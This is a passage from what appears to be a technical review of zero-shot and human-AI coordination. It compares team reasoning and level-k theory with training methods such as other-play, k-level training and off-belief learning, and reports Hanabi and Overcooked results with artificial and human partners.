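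Team reasoning also explains some choices that level-k theory gets wrong in games without symmetric options. Colman and colleagues discuss the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or hares. They get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the one hunting hares gets 8 and the other gets nothing. A level-1 player expects 4.5 from hunting the stag and 7.5 from hunting hares, so hunts hares, and players at every higher level do the same. Team reasoners hunt the stag. Colman and Stirk reported in 1998 that 79% of people in an experimental Stag Hunt chose the stag.

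But an agent that correctly predicts team reasoning shouldn't always join in. With the payoffs above, a hunter can expect a higher score from hunting the stag only if the partner hunts it more than seven-eighths of the time. If 79% of partners hunt the stag, the agent can expect about 7.1 from hunting the stag and 7.8 from hunting hares. The pair's expected total, however, is about 15.9 if the agent hunts the stag and only 9.3 if it hunts hares. The right choice therefore depends on whether the agent's developers want it to maximise its own score or the pair's. This conflict doesn't arise in the lever game, where both players always receive the same score, so the agent's only risk there is that too few people will team reason.

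### Programs that plan as a group

Cognitive scientists have built versions of team reasoning for tasks that take many moves. *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho, Austerweil and colleagues, 2016) combines two kinds of planning in one model. To cooperate, the model plans as if a single agent controlled both players, then carries out its own part of the plan. To compete, it uses level-k planning. It decides which to do by inferring the other player's intentions.

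*Theory of Minds* (2019) extends this approach to larger groups. It combines joint planning and level-k planning by nesting either inside the other. For example, player A can best-respond to B and C, who are cooperating with each other against a naive version of A. An agent built this way doesn't have to assume that everyone reasons the same way.

When several joint plans are equally good, these programs can often use the partner's moves to work out which one to follow. In *Too many cooks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues study agents that sometimes work on one task together and sometimes divide it up. Each agent considers different ways of dividing the work, raises the probability of those that fit what its partners are doing, and chooses its own task accordingly.

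In "Imagined We" models, each player imagines a single mind with its own beliefs, desires and intentions that controls all the players like parts of a body. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) uses this idea to model how partners communicate. The same idea can also help players agree on a goal without communicating. In *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation*, hunters start with random guesses about which target "we" are chasing and converge on the same one, because each hunter's movements give the others evidence about the shared goal. A small early lead for one target therefore tends to grow.

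*Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"* compares the Imagined We model with agents that learned to hunt together by sharing their rewards. People and the Imagined We agents kept performing well as teams, but the reward-sharing agents did not. This fits Gold and Sugden's argument that a shared payoff is not enough to make players act as a team. But the comparison isn't a clean test of that argument, because the two kinds of agent also differed in how they made their choices.

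None of this helps much in the lever game, where the players choose only once and can't watch each other first. A joint planner that considered each lever separately would find nine plans worth 1 point and might pick any of them, as agents trained by self-play do. To choose the 0.9-point lever, it would have to compare rules that a stranger could also follow.

### Other explanations of the same choices

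Several other theories predict that people will choose high in a Hi-Lo game, so we might not need team reasoning to explain it. The simplest is payoff dominance, the principle that players reject an equilibrium if another one is better for all of them. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made it an axiom of rationality in 1988, but regarded it as a temporary workaround that didn't explain why players choose this way. Gold (2014) argues in *Team reasoning and cooperation* that team reasoning explains why they do.

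An agent may not need team reasoning's explanation. Faillo and colleagues note that payoff dominance also selects the unique lower-paying option once we allow for players being unable to tell the better ones apart. But payoff dominance doesn't select an equilibrium when the players prefer different ones. Suppose matching on A pays one player 10 and the other 4, while matching on B pays both 6. Neither match is better for both players, but a team that maximises the average payoff chooses A, and a team that dislikes inequality enough chooses B. Team reasoning therefore covers more games, but the agent has to know which group utility function people use.

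Jennifer Misyak, Nick Chater and colleagues developed the theory of virtual bargaining, in which people ask what they would agree to if they could negotiate. If the answer is obvious, they act on it without negotiating. Gold treats this as close to Sugden's idea of cooperation for mutual advantage. In the lever game, players who could talk would agree on a particular 1-point lever, so the theory must be limited to agreements that each player could work out alone. It then selects the 0.9-point lever, as team reasoning does. The two theories can differ when the best outcome for the group leaves one member worse off, since that member would not agree to it.

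Colman and colleagues propose strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which players choose as if their partner could foresee their choice and would make the best reply. In the tennis example, a player who reasons this way expects 2 from high and 1 from low, so chooses high. The theory also predicts that people will hunt the stag, and it doesn't require them to think as a group. But in the lever game, such a player expects 1 point from each of the nine better levers and 0.9 from the other, so the theory gives no reason to pull the 0.9-point lever or to prefer any one of the nine.

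Colman and colleagues tested cognitive hierarchy theory, team reasoning and strong Stackelberg reasoning in two experiments, using games with no obvious best outcome for both players. Level-1 reasoning was the most common, especially in the more complicated games. Team reasoning appeared in both the simpler and more complicated games, and strong Stackelberg reasoning was fairly common in the simpler ones. Faillo and colleagues suspect that the games, which had three or four options per player and many different payoffs, were too hard for people to think through, which could have made level-1 reasoning look more common than it is in easier games. Most players considered at least two of these ways of reasoning before they chose, so an agent that knew how someone had reasoned in one game couldn't be sure how they would reason in the next.

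## What label-free training methods assume about a partner

Every training method gives an agent a partner to practise with, and the agent learns to respond to partners of that kind. The practice partner therefore acts as a partner model, even if the developers never call it one.

Two families of methods for zero-shot coordination make assumptions about a partner that resemble team reasoning and level-k theory. Other-play pairs an agent with a relabelled copy of itself, and in the lever game it favors the lever that a team reasoner would pull. K-level training and off-belief learning start from a partner that acts at random, and in the lever game they lead to the same choice as level-k theory. K-level training is taken directly from that theory, and the off-belief learning paper cites cognitive hierarchies as an inspiration. The other-play paper does not mention team reasoning, so the comparison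 with it is an interpretation of the method.

### Hanabi

Researchers have compared these methods mainly on the card game Hanabi. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, numbered 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so only the partner can see them. Together the players build one pile for each color, starting with the 1 and ending with the 5. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. A hint points out every card of one color or one number in the partner's hand. The team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a pile. Playing a card that doesn't fit loses the team one of its three lives. The score is the number of cards on the piles, up to 25. Under the usual rules, a team that loses all its lives scores nothing.

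Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. If two partners point out a card's color only when that card is playable, "green" also means "play this card". Agents trained by self-play develop many such codes, which differ from one training run to the next.

### Other-play

A symmetry of a task is a way of relabelling its situations and actions that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of permuting the five colors. Permuting the numbers isn't a symmetry, because a 1 has to be played before a 2.

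A policy is a rule that tells an agent what to do given everything it has observed. Let J(π¹, π²) be the average score when the two players follow the policies π¹ and π². Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J. Other-play looks for the pair with the highest value of

E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random, φ(π²) is the partner's policy after that relabelling, and E is the average over all the symmetries.

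Developers train agents this way by drawing a new relabelling for each agent before every game. In Hanabi, one agent might see the red cards as blue while the other sees them as yellow. Each agent observes and acts in its own version of the game, and the software translates between the versions. Otherwise training proceeds as in self-play. A code that gives red a special meaning no longer earns points, because the two agents rarely agree on which cards are red.

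In the lever game, suppose each agent pulls the 0.9-point lever with probability x and otherwise pulls a 1-point lever. Even if the partner always prefers the same 1-point lever, the relabelling spreads that preference evenly over all nine. The average score is therefore

0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9,

which is 0.9 if both agents always pull the 0.9-point lever and about 0.11 if they never do. Team reasoners compare the same two numbers when they choose between rules that each of them could follow separately. Other-play takes for granted that the partner is following the same rule, so it corresponds to the simple version of team reasoning and not to Bacharach's circumspect one.

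The training process still has to find the best policy. An agent that began by pulling all ten levers equally often and adjusted in small steps would move away from the 0.9-point lever, because that lever is the better choice only if the partner pulls it more than about 11% of the time. But in Hu and colleagues' 2020 experiment, other-play agents settled on the 0.9-point lever, both in training and with partners from other runs.

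In Hanabi, they trained 12 agents with each method, varying the random starting point and the neural network's design, and paired every agent with every other. Adding other-play to the method that had averaged 2.52 points in cross-play raised its score to 15.32. Adding it to a version that trained agents to predict whether their own cards were playable raised the cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07. All these agents scored about 24 in self-play.

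Some arbitrary codes remained after training with other-play. One agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colors doesn't change this code, so other-play doesn't remove it, but a stranger couldn't guess it.

### When several policies are equally good

Hu and colleagues argued that if one developer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. Their argument relied on other-play having a single best policy in each task. Treutlein and colleagues showed that a task can have several best other-play policies that don't work together.

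The label-free coordination game formalizes the idea of coordinating without labels. Each developer receives the same task, but with its actions, observations and situations renumbered at random. Each developer trains a whole team, keeps one agent from it, and sends that agent to play the original task with the other developers' agents. The label-free coordination problem is to find one learning algorithm to recommend to all the developers.

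Treutlein and colleagues then considered a game with two levers and two rounds. The players gain 1 point in each round if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. In the first round they have no reason to prefer either lever, so they match half the time. If they match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

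Two players who both repeat their first choice score 0.5 points on average, and so do two players who both switch. But if one repeats and the other switches, they average −0.5, because they always miss in the second round after matching in the first. Other-play gives no basis for choosing between the two policies, because swapping the names of the levers turns "left, then left" into "right, then right", which is still repeating. Team reasoners would have the same difficulty, since their argument works only if one combination of choices is better for the group than any other.

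Adding a third lever solves the problem. Players who match should repeat their choice, because switching would leave them two levers to choose from. Players who don't match can both move to the lever that neither pulled.

For tasks without such a solution, Treutlein and colleagues proposed other-play with tie-breaking. Each developer trains several agents with other-play, scores them all with the same tie-breaking function, and keeps the agent with the highest score. Their function was a neural network with fixed random weights that took a record of the agents' play, with the labels removed, and output a number. They proved that this method is an optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem. In their experiments, developers who chose from up to 32 agents each came close to the best possible cross-play score.

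But the developers now have to agree on an arbitrary function in advance, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without arbitrary agreements. Treutlein and colleagues accept that some tie-breaks are more natural than others. For example, a preference for simplicity could justify repeating a successful choice. In other games, they found no sensible tie-break. In one of these, the players again have two rounds to match, and then one player has an unrelated task in a third round. The extra task makes the players distinguishable, so the optimal policies use it to decide which player switches levers after a miss. But a stranger could just as easily expect the other player to switch. Choosing at random would be more sensible for both players, but no optimal solution to the formal problem does this.

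They conclude that the formal problem doesn't capture the aim of zero-shot coordination. They suggest a revision in which developers can share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they leave it to others to make the new problem precise.

### K-level training

K-level training applies level-k theory to tasks too large to solve by hand. Cui, Hu and colleagues made it work in Hanabi, as they describe in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022). The basic method has three steps:

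1. Let level 0 choose at random among the legal moves.
2. Train level 1 to score as highly as possible with level 0 as its partner.
3. Freeze level 1, train level 2 with it as the partner, and continue upwards in the same way.

A random partner's hints carry no hidden meaning, so a level-1 agent learns to take hints literally. Higher-level agents can then learn to give useful hints to partners who will interpret them literally.

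The early results were poor. In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained ten levels and never got a cross-play score above 6.87. With five levels and a better training setup, Cui and colleagues reached 17.17. But their level-5 agents scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent from their own run and only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lost all their lives in about 20% of games with the unfamiliar agents, compared with 0.4% with the familiar one. The agents had picked up arbitrary codes, even though every run started from the same random player.

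In the lever game, for example, a level-1 player in theory picks one of the nine 1-point levers at random each time, but a trained network is likely to settle on one lever because of small accidents in its training. Level 2 and every level above it then learn to pull that lever. Agents from the same run match every time, but agents from different runs match one time in nine. Hu and colleagues wrote that k-level methods "would necessarily fail" in this game.

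Cui and colleagues reduced the problem in Hanabi by training all five levels at the same time. Each level responded to a partner that was still changing and acting partly at random, so it couldn't rely on that partner's quirks. The cross-play score rose to 22.14. Another agent, trained to respond to the whole hierarchy with most weight on the top two levels, scored 23.29. A hierarchy in which each level responded to a mixture of all the lower ones, as in cognitive hierarchy theory, scored 21.42.

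Neither change would help in the lever game. With a partner who acts partly at random, a 1-point lever still looks better than the 0.9-point one, and two training runs may settle on different 1-point levers.

### Off-belief learning

A level-1 agent has no reason to give its partner useful information, because it expects the partner to act at random in the future as well as in the past. Off-belief learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) introduced in a paper of the same name, uses different assumptions for the past and the future. The agent interprets past moves as if they came from a simple starting policy π₀, but plans as if everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on.

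Let B₀(s | h) be the probability of a hidden situation s, such as a particular hand of cards, given the history h and the assumption that the players followed π₀ up to that point. The value of an action a is

Q(a | h) = Σ B₀(s | h) × [immediate reward from a in s + expected later rewards if all players follow π₁],

summed over every situation s. The policy π₁ chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a small number that controls how often it departs from the best action. In Hanabi, training goes as follows:

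1. Start with a π₀ that chooses legal moves at random.
2. Record many games between players who follow π₀, and train a network to estimate a player's hidden cards from the history.
3. Whenever the agent has to evaluate a move, draw a possible hand from that network, simulate the move and the partner's reply under π₁, and use the resulting points to improve π₁.
4. To reach the next level, use the finished π₁ as the new π₀ and repeat.

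If a partner hints that a card is green, the level-1 agent learns only that the card is green, because it assumes the partner plays at random. A level-2 agent assumes the hint came from a level-1 player, who tries to share useful facts.

Off-belief learning and a cognitive hierarchy act differently in the cat-and-dog game, where the first player can signal with a light bulb without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or quit for 1 point. Hu and colleagues found that level 1 of a cognitive hierarchy quits, because a random partner wouldn't use the information. Level 1 of off-belief learning removes the wall and gets 5 points. It therefore resembles a level-1 player when it interprets past moves and a team reasoner when it plans future ones, though its inventors don't describe it in those terms.

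"Off-Belief Learning" proves that in games where players take turns, a given π₀ and T always lead to the same π₁, so separate training runs should agree. The proof doesn't cover the lever game, where players move at the same time. That game has no earlier moves to interpret, so off-belief learning reduces to self-play and could settle on any of the 1-point levers.

Hu and colleagues suggest converting such games into turns, where the second player can't see the first player's move. The second player assumes that the first chose at random. When T is small, the second player therefore almost always pulls one of the nine 1-point levers at random, as a level-1 player would. The first player expects this and also pulls a 1-point lever, so the two match one time in nine. Further levels don't change the result, because they start from a policy that already avoids the 0.9-point lever.

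### Partners from other methods

An agent that does well with agents from other runs of its training method may still do badly with people. Before testing agents with people, researchers often test them with proxy bots that learn to imitate recorded human play. For the studies of k-level training and off-belief learning, the developers trained a proxy called Clone Bot on games from a popular board-game website (208,974 games, according to Cui and colleagues). The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi.

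| Method | With other runs of the same method | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level, one level at a time | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels together | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| K-level with an added best response | 23.29 | 16.59 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-play agents coordinated well with each other, but with Clone Bot they scored barely half as much as agents trained with the best of the other methods. In almost every run, they had learned to use number hints to tell a partner to play a card, which was not the convention in the human games. They scored 22.81 with another agent that used number hints this way and 4.05 with an agent that used color hints for the same purpose.

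The best k-level and off-belief learning scores with Clone Bot, 16.59 and 16.76, are too close to rank. Hu and colleagues measured 16.76 for level 4 of off-belief learning, but Cui and colleagues measured 16.00 for the same level, slightly below the score of their own method.

A random partner was therefore the better starting point for Hanabi, but this doesn't show that people are level-k reasoners. A random partner is useful in training mainly because it discourages secret codes, and literal hints are a safe basis for playing with almost anyone. The same starting point works poorly in the lever game, where the players have no facts to share and just have to choose the same option.

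### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Other-play works only if developers can list the symmetries of a task, which is hard for complicated tasks. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn them. Each developer trains a set of agents by self-play, then searches for ways of relabelling the agents' observations and actions that leave their scores about the same. Other-play uses these learned relabellings in place of listed symmetries. They include more than the true symmetries, because two policies can earn the same score in different ways.

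In Hanabi, agents trained with a common learning algorithm had an average cross-play score of 4.02 without other-play, 8.61 with other-play and all 120 color symmetries, and 21.64 with just 11 learned relabellings. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell sharply, from about 162 to 28. Like other-play, the method also has trouble with the two-round game. Muglich and colleagues report that it fails when there are only two levers, because no relabelling turns "repeat" into "switch".

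Developers can also train agents to respect symmetries without identifying the symmetries themselves. Many learning algorithms give agents a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so that they keep exploring. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues proved that a large enough bonus makes an idealised version of training reach the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) recommends that agents always take their most probable action after training, to remove the randomness.

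They illustrate the idea with a game that has three options. Two are risky, paying 2 points if both players pick the same one but losing 2 if one player picks the first and the other picks the second. The third pays 1 point whatever the partner does. Ordinary training settles on one of the risky options, and agents from different runs often clash. With a large enough bonus, agents from every run choose the safe option.

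The result is different in the lever game if the bonus keeps both agents close to pulling all ten levers equally often. The 1-point levers then earn slightly more on average, so they end up slightly more probable. If the agents then always take the most probable action, they pull a 1-point lever and match one time in nine. The method respects the symmetries, as other-play does, but in this game it makes the same choice as a level-1 player. Forkel and colleagues give their own examples of games in which the method misses the best symmetric policy.

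Respecting symmetries isn't enough in some tasks. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) give the example of two players who must pick the same card out of five. Other-play stops them from always picking green, but doesn't determine which card they should pick instead. In their method, each agent receives a map of its partner's attention and learns to focus on the same objects. The players have seven steps to settle on a card before they choose. This method had the highest cross-play scores in all three games tested, but it needs a channel that shows each player the other's attention and time to use it, which two people who pull a lever at the same moment don't have.

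Agents that write programs have changed the comparison again. Chirra and colleagues tested several approaches to Hanabi with outside partners, using both proxy bots trained on human games and Will-Hanabi, a player-written bot that follows a published set of human conventions.

| Method | With other runs of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bonus for unpredictability | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
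| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Agreement between separate runs is now nearly perfect, but the method with the most agreement did worst with both outside partners. Supplying the conventions in words greatly raised the score of Claude's programs with Will-Hanabi but slightly lowered it with the bots trained on human games. The method in the last row trains a neural network by self-play and rewards it for choosing the same moves as a program that follows the conventions. It scored higher with Will-Hanabi than two copies of Will-Hanabi do together, which average 21.05.

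### Discarded labels

Other-play, k-level training and off-belief learning all discard the labels that people could use to coordinate. Suppose one of the nine 1-point levers is red. If the developers describe the task only by its payoffs, other-play shuffles the red lever with the other eight and still favors the 0.9-point lever. K-level training starts from a partner who pulls the red lever no more often than any other, so the agent settles on it in only one training run out of nine. If nearly everyone pulls the red lever, both agents will usually fail to match a person.

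Developers could correct either method by hand. They could specify in other-play that the red lever differs from the rest, which removes it from the set of symmetric options and makes it the best choice, worth 1 point. Or they could start k-level training from a level 0 that usually pulls the red lever. Either way, they would have to know beforehand which differences people notice. The label-free methods are designed to avoid this question, because a focal point depends on shared experience that two unfamiliar players may not have.

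Ignoring labels can lower payoffs even between artificial agents. Hayler and colleagues tested programs written by language models on a small card game with two equally good codes and a safe option with a lower payoff. The programs nearly always agreed on the code that matched the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2 in alphabetical order. Label-free methods can't use that order, so agents trained with them take the safe option. In another version, the reverse matching had a higher payoff. Some programs chose the alphabetical code and others chose the one with the higher payoff, so they often failed to coordinate, while the label-free methods were unaffected.

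## Learning from human data instead, and trials with people

Developers can find out which differences people notice by watching them choose. They can record people's choices in a task, fit a model to the records and train the agent to respond to that model, without deciding whether people are level-k players or team reasoners. In the lever game, they could ask a few hundred people to pull a lever, then multiply the share who pulled each lever by its payoff. If 30% pulled the leftmost lever, which pays 1 point, and 15% pulled the 0.9-point lever, the leftmost would earn the agent an average of 0.30 points and the other 0.135, so the agent would pull the leftmost.

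The sample has to be fairly large. If 15% of people pull the 0.9-point lever and the rest have no favorite, that lever is the agent's best choice, but only narrowly, because the share has to exceed about 11%. A survey of 50 people would estimate the share with a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the estimate could easily fall below 11%. With about 300 people, the standard error falls to 2 percentage points.

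Counting works only for choices people have already faced. In a longer game, nearly every situation is new, so the developers need a model that generalizes from the recorded situations to similar ones.

### Predicting choices in small games

Neural networks such as GameNet can learn to predict choices in small two-player games from the payoffs. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used a much larger dataset of more than 90,000 choices in over 2,400 computer-generated games. Their network predicted people's choices better than the leading behavioral theories did. Using an interpretable version of it, they found that people's ability to respond well and to reason about the other player depended on the game's complexity. A level-k model with one fixed mixture of levels does not account for this effect of complexity.

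A network given only payoffs ignores labels, as Wright and Leyton-Brown's models do. Hu and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that most research of this kind also deals with small payoff tables or single decisions, not long cooperative tasks in which players have incomplete information. For those tasks, researchers usually copy human play directly.

### Copying people, then responding to the copy

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. They have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

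The method has three steps:

1. Record people playing with each other.
2. Train a network to predict a player's next move from the current situation. This is called behavioral cloning, and the network is a clone of the players.
3. Make the clone the agent's partner, and train the agent by trial and error to score as highly as possible with it.

Carroll and colleagues had only about 16 recorded games for each of five kitchens. They used half to train a clone as the agent's partner and half to train a second clone for testing. To help the clones generalize from so little data, they described each situation with 64 hand-picked features, such as where the nearest onion was. The clones still got stuck sometimes, so they added a rule that made a clone move at random after three steps in one place.

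The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. Agents trained with a clone scored significantly higher overall than agents trained by self-play or with a population of other agents. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two, where the clones were poor imitations of people. In some cases, a person and an agent also outscored two people playing together.

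In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise. They kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent kept to the shorter route when fetching soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

The clone-trained agents had a smaller advantage with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which a clone can't do.

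### Varied partners instead of human data

Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the clone-trained agents did well only because clones behave unpredictably, which would prepare an agent for many kinds of partner whether or not the clones resembled people. But two years later, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained agents that did better with people than clone-trained agents did.

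Fictitious co-play begins with 32 agents trained separately by self-play from different random starting points. The developers save each agent when it is untrained, when it has reached half its final score and when it has finished training. This gives them 96 practice partners with different conventions and levels of skill. They then train a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them.

Practising with unskilled partners as well greatly improved the agent's performance. With a clone of human players, it averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had practised only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

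In the trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. Fictitious co-play made the most deliveries overall, and participants preferred it to every alternative, including the clone-trained agent.

However, the clones in this comparison learned from even less data than Carroll's, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and divided them between two clones. The trial therefore shows that varied artificial partners can be better than a clone trained on a few games, but not how they compare with one trained on many.

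Artificial partners that train only to score points also never learn to do things that people like but that lower the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish, but the human player dislikes onions and gathers only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play spoils the tomato soup, because none of its practice partners was trained to make one.

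Several later trials compared ways to make practice partners more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) had 25 people play 20 games with four agents. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) used 130 participants from a Chinese university, 70 of whom had never played Overcooked. In one kitchen, people got on well with an agent that always walked counterclockwise, because they could easily adapt to it. So an agent that never adapts can still be a good partner if people quickly see what it is doing and have time to adjust.

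### Trials in Hanabi

In 2020, Hu and colleagues ran the first Hanabi trial of an agent trained for zero-shot coordination, recruiting 20 people from a board game club who knew the game but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent, which had trained with its colors randomly relabelled, and one with a self-play agent. For each shuffled deck, one person played with the other-play agent and another with the self-play agent.

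People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points from games in which they lost all their lives. That happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so a good cross-play score did not guarantee success with people.

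*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the other-play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.709), though a trial of this size could have missed a moderate difference. But people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about trust, teamwork and understanding. With SmartBot, more experienced players also scored higher than less experienced ones, while the corresponding trend with the other-play agent was not significant. This may be because SmartBot uses common human conventions, which experienced players would recognize.

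Neither agent had learned from human games. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a clone of human players on about 240,000 games from a board-game website. The clone predicted 64% of the moves in games it had not seen. They trained one agent as a plain best response to this clone. For a second agent, they used search to create stronger versions of the clone that still played like people, then trained the agent to respond to those versions while favoring moves that people make. The second agent also searched ahead during play to avoid serious mistakes.

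They recruited 56 testers with a wide range of experience. Each tester played one game with each agent and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The testers didn't know which partner was which. In this trial a team that lost all its lives scored nothing, so the scores aren't comparable with those from 2020.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the second agent |
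|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both agents scored higher on average than the human experts, but the standard errors were between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The results by partner skill are more informative. Experts did very well with other experts, who tend to know the same few sets of conventions, and much worse with beginners. The agents had learned from a broader population and did better with beginners and intermediate players. When experts played repeatedly with the agents, they averaged 21.21 points with the plain best response and 22.23 with the second agent (p = 0.097).

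The largest of these Hanabi trials compared eight agents. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play four games with one agent and four with another, then rate each agent as a teammate. Agents trained with off-belief learning, which interpret their partner's past moves as if a simpler player had made them, received some of the highest ratings. The agent trained with other-play received low ratings, even though it had the highest average score when paired with agents trained by other methods.

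The score a person and an agent achieved together was only weakly related to the rating. The correlation was 0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. People reacted more strongly to moves that looked foolish. They could press a button whenever a move seemed questionable. Of the presses that came after an agent played a card, 43% were for a card the agent should have known was unplayable.

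These studies measure different things, and developers have lacked a common test. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides one for Hanabi. Developers train an agent using 3,079 human games, and the agent then plays 1,000 games with clones of human players, which were trained on a much larger private collection. The organizers keep the clones on their own servers so nobody can train against them. In an optional second test, the agent predicts people's moves in unseen games. All the human games follow the H-group conventions, a published set of strategies, so the clones represent one community rather than Hanabi players in general.

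Researchers are still developing ways to measure what people think of their partners. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used Hanabi to test new questionnaires. Its 94 participants played two rounds with another person, two with a rule-based bot and two with a bot that had learned by playing with the rule-based one.

### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

Most Overcooked agents train and play in the same kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general habits, which people would find easier to work with. Jha and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training a self-play agent in many different computer-generated kitchens, and found that it coordinated better both with new people and in new kitchens.

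Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined variety in partners with variety in environments. They trained agents separately by self-play across many kitchens, saved versions at different stages of training, and used them as partners for a new agent. The new agent also had to predict the kitchen's next state, which requires anticipating its partner's moves.

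The first experiment used a simple game in which two players score by standing on the same one of two goals. This is like a pure coordination game, except that the players can watch each other move. Agents trained only by self-play, but with varied goal locations, handled new locations well. When the partner was also new, they did only about half as well as agents trained with both varied locations and varied partners, because varying the locations had not stopped them from forming private conventions.

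In the Overcooked trial, 73 people played with agents from six training methods in two kitchens. The agent trained with both kinds of variety had the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable. It had never trained in either kitchen, while agents from four of the other five methods had trained in both.

Two other recent projects also rely on varied partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with a range of imperfect partners and tested them with 40 people in one-minute Overcooked games. The agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives its artificial partners limits on perception and movement based on human physiology. Its trial with people, which had not taken place as of October 2026, will test whether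 the methods that rank highest in cross-play also rank highest with people. The Hanabi results give reason to doubt that they will.

### Outside the data

The main objection to fitted models is that they can fail in situations unlike those in the data, and an agent trained with the model can make this worse. The plain best response from Hu and colleagues' 2022 work averaged 23.19 points with its clone, while two copies of the clone averaged 19.72. Hu and colleagues suspect it had partly learned to exploit flaws in the clone. For example, it might have found a strange move that made the clone play better but would only confuse a person.

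Carroll and colleagues saw a more obvious failure when they gave a planning program a clone as its model of the partner. The program did well when its partner was that clone, but got stuck in loops with a different clone of people playing the same game.

Recorded games between people also omit some of what happens when a person plays with an agent. Siu and colleagues note that people may lose trust in an agent and start playing differently. An agent trained on games between people has no examples of this change in its training data.

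Developers have several ways to reduce these failures. Carroll and colleagues suggest collecting new games between people and the current agent, then retraining the clone on them. The second agent in the 2022 Hanabi trial had an additional safeguard. In training, it learned to choose the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log π(a),

where Q(a) is the number of points the agent expects after the move, π(a) is the probability that the clone would make it, and λ was 0.1. If people make one move 50% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, the rarer move must promise about 0.46 more points before the agent will choose it. This discourages the agent from steering the game into situations that people rarely create.

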